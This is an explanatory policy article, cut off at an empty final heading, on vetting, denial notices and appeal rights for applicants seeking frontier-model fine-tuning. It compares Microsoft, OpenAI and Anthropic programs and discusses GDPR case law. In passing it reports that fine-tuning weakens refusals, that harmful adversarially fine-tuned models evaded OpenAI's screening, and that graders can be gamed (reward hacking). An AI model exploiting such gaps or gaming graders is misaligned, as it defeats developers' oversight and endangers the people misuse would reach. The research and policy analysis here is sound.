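# Transparency and appeal rights for applicants denied access to frontier model fine-tuning

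## Fine-tuning access and why developers vet applicants

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on a customer's own data or graded tasks, which changes how the model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to summarize records in a fixed format, or a software firm might train one to follow its coding conventions. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, sell fine-tuning as a service but limit who can buy some forms of it. For example, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for its cloud customers, lists this form of fine-tuning for OpenAI's GPT-5 as available by invitation only.

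Before giving access, a developer may vet applicants by checking who they are, what they intend to do and how well they can secure the access. A denial is a refusal to give a particular applicant access. It differs from withdrawing a product from everyone, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it closed its fine-tuning platform to new users. Denied applicants usually aren't told why they were denied or how to contest the decision, and several researchers and policy groups want developers to change this. There is little public evidence on fine-tuning denials. Programs that vet users of restricted cybersecurity and biology capabilities publish more about themselves, and they are the closest practice that outsiders can observe.

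### How a customer fine-tunes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. The customer writes prompts, pairs each with the answer the model should give, and uploads the file. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. The customer then picks a base model and starts a training job, which may run for minutes or hours. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, until its outputs resemble the examples. The customer then receives an identifier for sending requests to the customized model, which runs on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI keeps the weights.

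Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model with scores instead of example answers. The customer supplies tasks and a grader, which scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Microsoft's example, the model must put arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100. The grader can be a simple text comparison, a short program or another language model following written instructions. The method suits problems where checking an answer is easier than writing a good one. It depends heavily on the grader, because a model can learn to score well without doing the task, which Microsoft warns customers about.

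Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, revoke access and update its safeguards, but loses these powers over any copy whose weights someone has downloaded. They would still reserve frontier systems for vetted organizations. But if a developer can switch off a customized model as soon as it sees abuse, then approving the wrong applicant is partly reversible, although the developer cannot undo what the model produced before anyone noticed. The application process therefore does not have to prevent all misuse by itself.

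### Why this access is riskier than ordinary use

An ordinary customer uses the model that the developer trained and tested, but fine-tuning produces a different model, whose safety behavior may have changed.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the developer has no bad intent. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu et al., 2026) reports on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, trained on five ordinary datasets. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. One Llama model complied with 0.7 percent of such requests before fine-tuning, and with 34 to 84 percent after the runs that weakened its refusals. General instruction-and-answer data caused most of the weakening, while math word problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact.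 Chance also affected the results, with differences of up to 26 percentage points between runs that used the same model and dataset but different random starting points.

So an honest customer with clean data can still end up with a model that refuses much less, and neither the customer nor the developer can reliably predict this from the data. The models in the experiment had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the percentages may not carry over to frontier systems, whose developers can add countermeasures. Encouragingly, a simple classifier using the models' internal states could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, so the training had not erased the distinction. If developers learn to restore the refusals after fine-tuning, this reason for restricting access will weaken.

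Deliberate misuse is the harder case, though developers do screen for it. Microsoft scans the training data, stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 safety categories, blocks it if too many answers in any category fail, and tells the customer which categories failed. Customers whose jobs fail therefore get reasons, which many applicants do not. Yet *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes eight harmful models that were all fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, on training data that basic content moderation did not flag. The paper also presents a better detector, an AI agent that inspects the data, questions the versions of the model from before and after training, and assigns a risk score from 0 to 10.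 The agent caught many more of the harmful jobs but still missed a large share.

If inspecting the job leaves gaps of that size, a developer has an obvious reason to look at the person submitting it.

### From the form to the answer

The application begins with a form. In OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, which concerns restricted cybersecurity capabilities and not fine-tuning, the company asks for identification and details of the applicant's professional use, and warns that incomplete answers may cause the request to fail. The developer then checks an individual's identity documents or verifies the organization. Next, a person or an automated system reviews whether the stated work makes sense and fits the applicant. The developer may also ask about security, because someone who steals a careful applicant's password can be as dangerous as a malicious applicant. The developer then makes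 a decision. For Anthropic's cyber verification program, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* gives a target of seven business days for a decision or a request for more information.

Developers' practices after a denial vary much more. A developer may respond with silence, which here includes a bare "no" as well as no reply. It may send a statement of reasons, which tells the applicant which grounds led to their denial. It may permit reapplication, which lets the applicant try again but involves no review of whether the first decision was right. Or it may offer an appeal, in which someone other than the first decision-maker reviews whether that decision was right.

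Reapplication is easy to confuse with appeal, so a developer that offers only reapplication can look more generous than it is. OpenAI lets some applicants it turns down for cyber access try the verification again, but its support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. A second attempt may help an applicant with a fixable problem, such as an expired document, but an applicant the system misjudged will probably submit the same facts and get the same answer.

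### False denials and false approvals

Vetting can turn away a legitimate applicant (a false denial) or admit one who intends misuse (a false approval). A developer that decides based on how suspicious an applicant seems has to set a threshold for denial, and a stricter threshold produces more false denials and fewer false approvals.

No developer appears to have published its error rates for applicants, but the detector that Egler and colleagues built illustrates the tradeoff between missing harmful cases and flagging harmless ones. Its figures are for training jobs, not people, and come from the version with every tool enabled.

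| Threshold | Harmless jobs wrongly flagged (compare false denials) | Harmful jobs caught | Harmful jobs missed (compare false approvals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0% | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Stricter | 1% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Strictest | 5% | 60.1% | 39.9% |

The first step appears to be a better tradeoff than the second, which adds less than four points of detection for five times as many false alarms. The first step's advantage is less certain than it looks, because the test included only 100 audits of harmless models, so one percent is a single audit. With a smaller set of tools, the same detector caught 45.3 percent with no false alarms, so the general pattern is more reliable than any one row.

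If these rates applied to 1,000 applicants, ten of whom intended misuse, the middle threshold would deny about ten legitimate applicants and five or six bad ones, so nearly two in three denials would be mistakes. The strictest threshold would deny about fifty legitimate applicants and six bad ones, raising the share of mistakes to about nine in ten. This would happen even with a fairly good vetting process, because honest applicants vastly outnumber the others. The strict threshold could still be justified, since one false approval might do more harm than fifty false denials. But a denial alone is weak evidence against the applicant.

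Ayala (2025), a Microsoft cloud customer, described in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* a fine-tuning job that failed because the screening found violent content in 70 places. The customer needed those examples to build a classifier, and the organization already had Microsoft's approval to adjust content filters on deployed models. By this account, the check worked as designed but blocked a legitimate customer.

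The two errors also differ in who notices them. A false approval may lead to an incident publicly linked to the developer. A false denial harms the applicant, and the developer never learns of the mistake unless there is some way to complain. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to tighten the threshold and little information about when to stop.

### What a denied applicant loses

Being denied access harms a company mostly by putting it at a competitive disadvantage. In 2026, Aspen Digital published a proposal by four Comcast employees on early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. They argue that selective access gives some firms in a sector a commercial advantage and leaves the others to guess whether risk, relevance or relationships decided it. Comcast may well want such access itself, so its employees have an interest in the argument, but it largely applies to fine-tuning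 too. An insurer that cannot train a frontier model on its claims data, while a rival can, needs to know whether to fix its security, change its plans or buy from someone else. Each option costs money, and only one may address the actual reason for the denial.

University groups work to grant schedules and often fall under rules about institutions. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programs that give academics model access, usage credits or computing time, which is broader and mostly less sensitive than fine-tuning. Nine stated at least one eligibility condition, and five admitted only certain types of institution. After being awarded a 25-seat workspace, Lavinda asked the university for permission to use it, as university policy required, and had no substantive answer 18 days later. A group that loses months to an unexplained denial may therefore have to wait again for its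 university's permission if it is later approved.

Safety researchers also face the problem that their legitimate work can look like misuse. Egler and colleagues, for example, needed harmful fine-tuned models to test their detector. An applicant who candidly described that plan would be describing nearly exactly what vetting is meant to prevent. Context would resolve the misunderstanding, but only if a reviewer asks for it or the applicant has a chance to provide it.

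Independent developers have the least recourse. Rules about institutional type exclude them from the start, and Microsoft directs customers interested in fine-tuning GPT-5 to their account team, which a sole trader may not have. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, makes a similar complaint about a different kind of access. Roughly 100 organizations are on a list approved to use certain frontier models during US government review, and De Mooy argues that without published criteria, researchers and smaller firms will never have the standing to negotiate their way onto it.

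All of these applicants can still download and fine-tune a model with public weights without asking anyone, which limits the harm of a denial. The remaining harm depends on how much better the frontier model is for the applicant's task, and someone who applied for frontier access presumably thought the difference mattered.

### The three proposed duties

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) calls developers' procedures for deciding who gets what access "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation", and proposes that companies write transparent procedures into their safety frameworks. Others have since proposed parts of such a procedure, usually for kinds of access other than fine-tuning. Together, these proposals amount to three duties.

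The first is to publish the access criteria, meaning the conditions an applicant must meet and the evidence the developer accepts. For biological AI tools, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* calls for criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied. The Comcast paper calls for both the criteria and the application process to be visible to applicants for early cyber access. With published criteria, people who plainly do not qualify can avoid applying, and those who nearly qualify can see what is missing before they apply.

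The second duty is to give each denied applicant a statement of reasons. An applicant who sees only the criteria cannot tell which of eight conditions led to the denial, or whether the reviewer misread a document.

The third is to allow an appeal. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended appeals against content-moderation decisions, with a fast track for researchers. De Mooy, writing about government review of models, treats published criteria, a written explanation and an appeal to a separate authority as a minimum, and says the appeal depends on the explanation because people cannot meaningfully challenge a decision they do not understand. An explanation without an appeal may help with a second application, but it does not correct a mistake in the original decision.

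The main objection to transparency and appeal rights is that applicants could game the vetting by changing what reviewers see without changing what the vetting is meant to measure. The same explanation in a denial letter can help a legitimate applicant improve weak security and a malicious one write a more convincing purpose while keeping the old intention. Reformers reply that a developer can publish its rules while keeping its detection methods secret, and De Mooy cites export controls, where the US government has long published technical thresholds and kept its assessment methods classified. Whether fine-tuning allows such a clear separation depends on which facts a malicious applicant can fake easily and which take real time or money to fake, even for someone who knows exactly what the reviewer will check.

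## How applicants are vetted, denied and answered today

### Who can fine-tune what

In August 2024, anyone with a paid OpenAI account could fine-tune GPT-4o, then one of the most capable models on sale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) listed a price of $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of training text and described two safeguards, automated safety tests on the customized models and monitoring of how customers used them. Neither safeguard required OpenAI to decide which customers should have access, so it had few denials to explain.

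The closest offer today is reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 through Microsoft's cloud, which is invitation-only even though Microsoft labels it generally available. Microsoft lists the older o4-mini model with no invitation requirement. In its May product news, Microsoft (2026) instead wrote that customers request GPT-5 access through the model catalog and need approval. Neither description gives access criteria, so a company cannot learn whether its industry, size, security or purpose will count. Neither states how long a decision takes or whether OpenAI, which made the model, has a say.

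"Invitation only" and "approval required" may describe the same process, but they would leave an unsuccessful customer in different positions. A company that applies and is rejected has a dated decision, while one that waits for an invitation can't show that anyone turned it down. If Microsoft promised to give reasons to every denied applicant, it could keep that promise and still tell the waiting company nothing. The promise would do little for such companies unless Microsoft treated an expression of interest as an application.

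GPT-5 is also no longer at the frontier. The version that Microsoft lists dates from August 2025, and OpenAI now sells GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends GPT-5.6 for new work, but the models it lists for fine-tuning all predate GPT-5: GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-4.1, and o4-mini. A customer who wants to fine-tune OpenAI's best current model appears to have no public way to apply.

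Microsoft also lets some customers tune Microsoft's own models, and access again depends on a relationship with the company. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced a private preview, available through engineers Microsoft assigns to customers. Microsoft's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own* offers licensed model weights, at first only through "Frontier Company" engagements, and refers interested customers to their account team. One customer, AT&T, reports that its tuned model outperforms GPT-6.1 Sol on standard analysis of its 5G network and costs a fiftieth as much. Microsoft chose that testimonial, so it isn't evidence of typical results. But if it is even roughly right, a competitor without an account team lacks access to something valuable.

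### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to everyone in three steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped organizations new to fine-tuning from starting training jobs. On July 2, it extended the block to existing customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). After January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to start a job, according to an OpenAI email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

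OpenAI's stated reason, which is unrelated to misuse, is that fewer customers need fine-tuning. It told them that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting these models is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning.

This leaves customers no decision to appeal, because OpenAI did not assess them individually. Even a hospital with perfect security and an obviously good purpose will be unable to start a job on January 7. The hospital can reasonably ask for notice and time to move, and OpenAI gave its active customers about eight months. The 60-day condition is a partial exception, since it depends on the individual customer's usage and OpenAI could misread its records, but a successful complaint would gain the customer only a few more months of training.

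So the three duties reformers propose would not have helped most of the customers who lost access to OpenAI's fine-tuning in 2026. These customers have alternatives. In February, Microsoft (2026) said it would keep training open on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which OpenAI is closing to training, until it retires those models. In May, Sawers noted that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* sells training of open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and lets customers own the result. Applicants who need GPT-5 or something better have the fewest substitutes and depend on an invitation.

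### A one-word reason from Microsoft

Microsoft publishes more about a different kind of restricted access, permission to turn its content filters partly or fully off. Any customer can adjust how strict the filters are without asking. Microsoft limits permission to turn them off to customers and partners that a Microsoft account team manages or that belong to an eligible program. These criteria describe the customer's commercial standing, and Microsoft says further requirements apply without specifying them.

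*Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a denial under this rule. Bell's startup handles sensitive material, and Microsoft's filters kept blocking a prompt that Bell considered harmless, even after Bell removed anything a filter might misread. The startup applied for modified filters. Microsoft denied the application with a notice that included the line "Application Denial Reason (Optional): Unmanaged", and added that it was not accepting applications for managed status.

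Bell's denial notice was good by the standards of this field. It gave a specific reason that matched a published criterion, so Bell could tell that the problem was not the startup's purpose or its security. But Bell couldn't act on this information, because Microsoft had closed the only way to fix the problem. If the startup really was unmanaged, Microsoft had applied its rule correctly, and an appeal wouldn't have helped either. Bell's complaint was about the rule itself, and publishing the criteria at least makes that kind of complaint possible.

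The word "Optional" suggests that reviewers may leave the reason blank, so another applicant could receive the same form without one. A general list of possible reasons is a poor substitute for a specific one. Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* provides such a list for applicants seeking model access on its government cloud. The first cause listed is "You are not an eligible customer", which gives a denied applicant no new information.

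*Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application* (坂井, 2025) quotes a notice from Microsoft's review team about an application to change abuse monitoring, another restricted setting. The team promised a review within about ten business days and gave the application a number to cite in any correspondence. This post and Bell's show that Microsoft already has a form with a field for reasons, a review team and a reference number for each case, which it could extend to GPT-5 fine-tuning without much invention. Neither case concerns fine-tuning, though, and two forum posts can't show how Microsoft treats most applicants.

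### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI asks some customers to verify themselves before they can use certain products, models or programs. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business supplies its legal name, address and, on request, a registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the business for compliance or risk. An individual photographs a government-issued ID and may have to take a selfie.

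OpenAI lists six common reasons for failure. Four concern the submission: details that don't match, an expired or blurry document, a portrait that differs from the selfie, and a scan or other unsupported type of document. Most applicants could fix these in an afternoon. Another reason is that the organization "does not meet current eligibility requirements". This may be impossible to fix, and OpenAI does not spell out the requirements in the list. The remaining reason is a technical fault during submission.

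The list helps people who have not applied yet. It is much less useful after a denial, because OpenAI will not give details of a specific decision or override one manually. A company that has checked every document and still fails can't tell whether a hidden eligibility rule excluded it or the software broke. Trying again makes sense only if the software broke. OpenAI presumably knows which happened and could tell the company in one sentence.

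Applicants can try again or appeal only if their notice offers those options. Each person may verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI warns that attempting several verifications may lead to blocked access. An applicant who encounters a fault, assumes the account is the problem and tries again from another one could therefore be blocked.

### Denials in OpenAI's cyber program

Daybreak, which OpenAI also calls Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted customers models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. It has two levels, Daybreak Blue and the higher Daybreak Red. It does not cover fine-tuning.

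OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, stronger login protection and a physical security key, and it names two key models, the TrustKey T110 and T120, that do not qualify. An eligibility page shows applicants the status of each condition. If people later lose access because their plan or security settings fall short, OpenAI tells them which requirement they no longer meet and how to start again.

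OpenAI already gives individual reasons for one class of decision, but not for decisions that depend on the verification checks, about which its support staff can give no details. This difference may be justified, because telling impostors which identity check they failed may help them forge better, while those told that a hardware key is missing still have to buy and register one. But honest applicants get the least information about the checks that are hardest to examine from outside.

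In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher who already belonged to Anthropic's cyber program describes applying as an individual. The outside identity check succeeded, but OpenAI's page then displayed a message that either the applicant's identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible, without specifying which. OpenAI's staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the program allowed no retries or appeals. The applicant had already retried four or five times because the page kept displaying prompts to do so.

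The applicant came to believe that this was a bug, not a denial. A teammate had seen the same retry message and got through after several attempts on different devices. The applicant had also mistakenly started an application for organizations before finding the one for individuals, and suspected that the two had conflicted. After a second public post, OpenAI's staff moved the case to a support ticket and said they would continue reviewing it there.

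This is one person's account, with no known outcome, and it doesn't show how often such cases occur. OpenAI may have had a sound reason for refusing. But its support process depends on applicants knowing whether they were denied or hit a technical fault, and they can't tell. OpenAI invites people with technical faults to contact Support with a screenshot and the time of the error, while Support can do nothing for people who were denied. When the same message covers both situations, an applicant with a fault may get the answer meant for a denial, which is what this applicant thought had happened. The applicant eventually got someone to look again by complaining in public, which favors people who are persistent and willing to disclose that they failed a security check.

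OpenAI's current guidance is a little more generous than what its staff told this applicant, since it allows some people a second attempt.

OpenAI also found a technical problem in its own verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and apologized for the disruption. Those users had to reapply under the current requirements, which may have been stricter for some than when they first applied, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI gave a reason and invited anyone who got stuck to reply to the email, but it left users to do the work of fixing its error. Restoring access while the new check ran would have been kinder to them, but riskier if the faulty process had let in people it should have stopped.

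### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out a fuller procedure. Like Daybreak, it relaxes a model's cyber safeguards for vetted users and does not cover fine-tuning. Its three tiers are Defense Access for security teams and individual researchers, Red Team Access for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and Specialized Access for teams that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic lists the evidence and security controls it expects at each tier.

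Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand is currently slowing Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. These targets replace its earlier single target of seven business days. An applicant whose review runs late can check its status online, but Anthropic attaches no consequence to missing a target.

Two features probably prevent some false denials. Anthropic may ask for more information instead of deciding, which lets an applicant clear up a misunderstanding. An applicant who requests a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues. A testing firm with limited documentation can therefore start some of its work, and it learns roughly what level of access its evidence supports. For fine-tuning, a developer could similarly approve supervised training on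 a narrow task while it considers a broader request.

Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can keep using its generally available models and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying when something has changed or the evidence is stronger, and suggests checking that the application came from the right account and used the right type of verification. This advice is good for someone whose application was incomplete but does little for someone whose complete application was misread by the reviewer, since that person has nothing new to send. Anthropic promises to email the decision but doesn't promise to explain it, and the program's description mentions no appeal.

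Anthropic used to publish more about why it turns organizations down. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, also from October 2026, listed five general grounds:

- the nature of the organization's work, since the program is for defense
- whether Anthropic can confirm who the organization is and what it does
- the legal environment it operates in, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them
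- whom the work ultimately serves, with more caution toward organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers
- the tier, because requirements rise with the level of access

The current version drops this list and describes acceptable evidence in much more detail. This is probably better for most applicants, because a list of accepted certificates is easier to act on than a phrase like "the nature of the work". But the old list included obstacles that no certificate can remove. A company that mainly serves police forces could have read it and guessed why it was denied. With only the current version, the same company may conclude that its evidence was weak and reapply every week with more.

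The old list also had limits. Anthropic said that one or more of the factors might apply, but did not commit to telling an organization which ones. The wording about legal environments could cover many countries. Still, the list was closer to a statement of reasons than anything in the current version. Removing it has no obvious security justification, since a company cannot easily change its customers or its country to fool a reviewer. Anthropic may have removed it only to tidy the text.

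The phrase "sole discretion" in the program's terms applies to approved users, not applicants. If Anthropic sees approved users breaking its policies, it may review, narrow or withdraw their access whenever it chooses. Tying withdrawal to a violation gives users some protection, but Anthropic alone decides whether it has seen one, and that is difficult to judge in security work. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work while it reduces false positives. A tester whom the safeguards flag for permitted work needs a second reviewer at least as much as a denied applicant does, and has more to lose, because colleagues and clients may by then depend on the access.

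### The US government's list

In 2026 the US government also began to influence which customers get early access to frontier models. An executive order in June set up a group, led by the National Security Agency, to design a framework for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. While the group worked, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected organizations for two weeks. The list of about 100 approved organizations that De Mooy criticized for its unpublished criteria dates from the same period. It covers early use of new models, and no public information connects it to fine-tuning.

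The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the government's "trusted partner" program, which gives companies the most advanced models before the public, as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Organizations that want to join lack criteria and, more basically, may not know who makes the decision. The executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing, so on paper developers still choose their own customers. But Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the executive branch now chooses which customers get access. If both are true, a developer can tell an excluded company that the government decided, while the government can reply that the arrangement is voluntary.

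Allen's organization, Protect Democracy, sued four federal offices on September 1, 2026, to make them answer a freedom-of-information request for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. If the suit succeeds, excluded organizations might see the rules, but they would still not learn how those rules were applied to them.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its highest cyber tier, in depth and "in collaboration with the US government". It does not specify which agency is involved or whether that agency can veto an applicant. The government's role makes every later remedy harder. If an agency's objection is decisive, Anthropic may not be free to tell the applicant what it was, and a second reviewer inside Anthropic may have no power to overrule it.

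Newcomers to this tier are also at a disadvantage. According to the earlier version of Anthropic's terms, members of Project Glasswing, a previous access program, move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models. A rival that missed that program has to go through the joint review, which has no target date. The Comcast employees warned about this kind of head start.

### The programs side by side

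The table compares what each program offers an applicant. "Not stated" means the organization's public description of the program does not address the point, though an unwritten practice may exist.

The programs differ widely in their criteria but little on appeals, and none promises an appeal to every applicant. Among the companies' programs, the row for fine-tuning is also the emptiest, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more about access to cyber capabilities that they consider dangerous. If security alone explained the secrecy, companies would be expected to publish less about cyber access than about fine-tuning. Microsoft's silence about GPT-5 fine-tuning more likely reflects limited capacity or the fact that account teams handle sales, in which case publishing the criteria would pose little security risk.

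| Program and kind of access | Published criteria | Individual reasons | Retry | Appeal | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: GPT-5 reinforcement fine-tuning | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft: content filters turned off | Managed customer or eligible program, plus unnamed requirements | Optional field; one word in Bell's case | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; about ten business days in a 2025 notice on abuse monitoring |
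| OpenAI: identity and business verification | Detailed for documents, vague on eligibility | No | Only if the notice offers it | Only if the notice offers it | Not stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak cyber access for individuals | Detailed for account security, vague on verification | Yes for plan and security settings, no for verification checks | Only if the process offers it | Support cannot override; staff told one applicant there were none | Not stated |
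| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Evidence and security controls for each tier | Not promised | After seven days | Not stated | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized |
| US government: early access to new models | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

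## What rights existing law gives a denied applicant

Whether a law requires a developer to give a denied applicant reasons depends on how broadly its definitions can be read, because legislators in the EU and the US did not write their main laws on automated decisions, platforms or credit reports with fine-tuning in mind. Those definitions are most likely to cover an individual in the EU whom an automated system turned down, and very unlikely to cover a company.

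### The freedom to choose customers

Both legal systems start from the rule that a private company may choose its customers. The US Supreme Court stated it in *Colgate* (1919): a business that isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly may decide for itself whom to deal with. In general, it doesn't have to explain its choice. There are exceptions, such as civil rights laws that forbid a developer to refuse customers because of their race. But it is usually legal for a developer to turn someone down because it feels uneasy about them.

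Developers have good reasons to want the freedom to deny applicants. They may face lawsuits and public blame if a customer misuses a fine-tuned model, so it seems unfair to make them serve someone they distrust. They also need to decide quickly. Anthropic's Red Team reviews for cyber access already run late, and a duty to defend every denial would take up the same reviewers' time. Some denials also rest on information that would help an attacker if disclosed.

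The argument for a company's freedom to refuse customers is weaker when only a few companies sell the service, because an applicant denied frontier fine-tuning may have no comparable alternative. Lawmakers responded to similar problems by requiring railways and telephone companies to serve the public on fair terms. Competition law can also require a dominant company to deal with others, but the conditions are strict. Under the leading EU case, *Bronner* (1998), the refused service generally has to be indispensable, and the refusal has to threaten to eliminate competition. A denied applicant would struggle to show this while older models and open ones remain available for fine-tuning.

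Reformers don't need to win that argument, because the three duties they propose would not force a developer to accept anyone. This largely answers the objection about liability for misuse. It only partly answers the objection about speed, since explanations take staff time. The strength of the security objection depends on what the reasons reveal.

### What the GDPR gives individuals

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals, including freelancers who apply for business purposes, but not companies. It also binds companies outside the EU, including US developers, if they offer services to people inside it.

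Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

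Most customers for fine-tuning are probably companies, and these rights don't cover them. If a developer refuses a company because its director's passport failed a check, the director can ask for their own data, but the refused applicant is the company. Even an individual applicant has to show that no human played a real part in the denial, which is hard to know from outside. OpenAI's support staff say they cannot override verification results, which suggests the process is automated, though another team might review the results. If no human can change the result and Article 22 applies, OpenAI's practice would be difficult to reconcile with the article's right to human intervention.

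The individual must also show that the effect was serious. A freelancer who loses access to a frontier model might lose an important client, or might only have to use the next-best model.

The ordinary right of access offers less but is more dependable, since it applies whether a human or a machine made the decision. It lets people see the personal data a company holds about them, and they can then have mistakes corrected. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A reviewer's comments on a fine-tuning application look similar, so the right may cover them too, although the developer could ask to withhold parts to protect other people's rights.

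### Two rulings on automated credit scores

Developers may buy identity or risk checks from outside vendors, which makes it harder to tell who made the decision. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a woman, and the lender then turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make or end a contract, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* summarizes. Otherwise, the person could have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to do so.

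The same reasoning could apply to fine-tuning access. If a vendor rates an individual as high-risk and the developer almost always denies such applicants, the vendor's rating may count as the decision, even if an employee of the developer formally issues the denial. The applicant could then demand an explanation from the vendor.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered how much such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a customer's €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain personal characteristics equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the information she received even suggested her credit was good.

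An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose the formula, the customer's value on each factor, the intervals that determined those values, and a year of comparable scores. The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be a proper explanation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For a fine-tuning applicant, this might be one sentence saying that the application would have passed if the business address had matched the official register.

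Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally blocked access to data in such cases. The Court held that such a blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

This could help with vetting, because a developer could show a sensitive detection rule to a regulator, whose staff have a duty of professional secrecy, without showing it to the applicant. The Vienna dispute concerned commercial secrets, though, and an authority might give more weight to secrecy when disclosure could help someone misuse a frontier model.

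The procedure is also slow. An Austrian court ruled in the customer's favor in October 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still deciding what the company had to tell her. GPT-5 fell behind the frontier in about a year. An applicant who waited as long as she did might not learn why the developer had denied them access until few people still wanted to use the model.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

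In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes many of the changes, says the proposal would change Article 22 of the GDPR from a ban with exceptions to a permission with conditions. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

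The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse, delay or charge for requests for personal data they consider abusive or excessive. This could harm denied applicants more than the rewrite of Article 22 would, because the right of access to their data is the right they can most rely on. A developer might call a request abusive if it suspected the applicant mainly wanted to learn how vetting works.

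None of this was law by late October 2026. An early compromise among the member states dropped the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on October 21. The European Parliament's political groups were still far apart two weeks earlier, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament had not agreed a position by October 22. Negotiations between the two institutions could not begin until it did.

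### EU laws on platforms and AI systems

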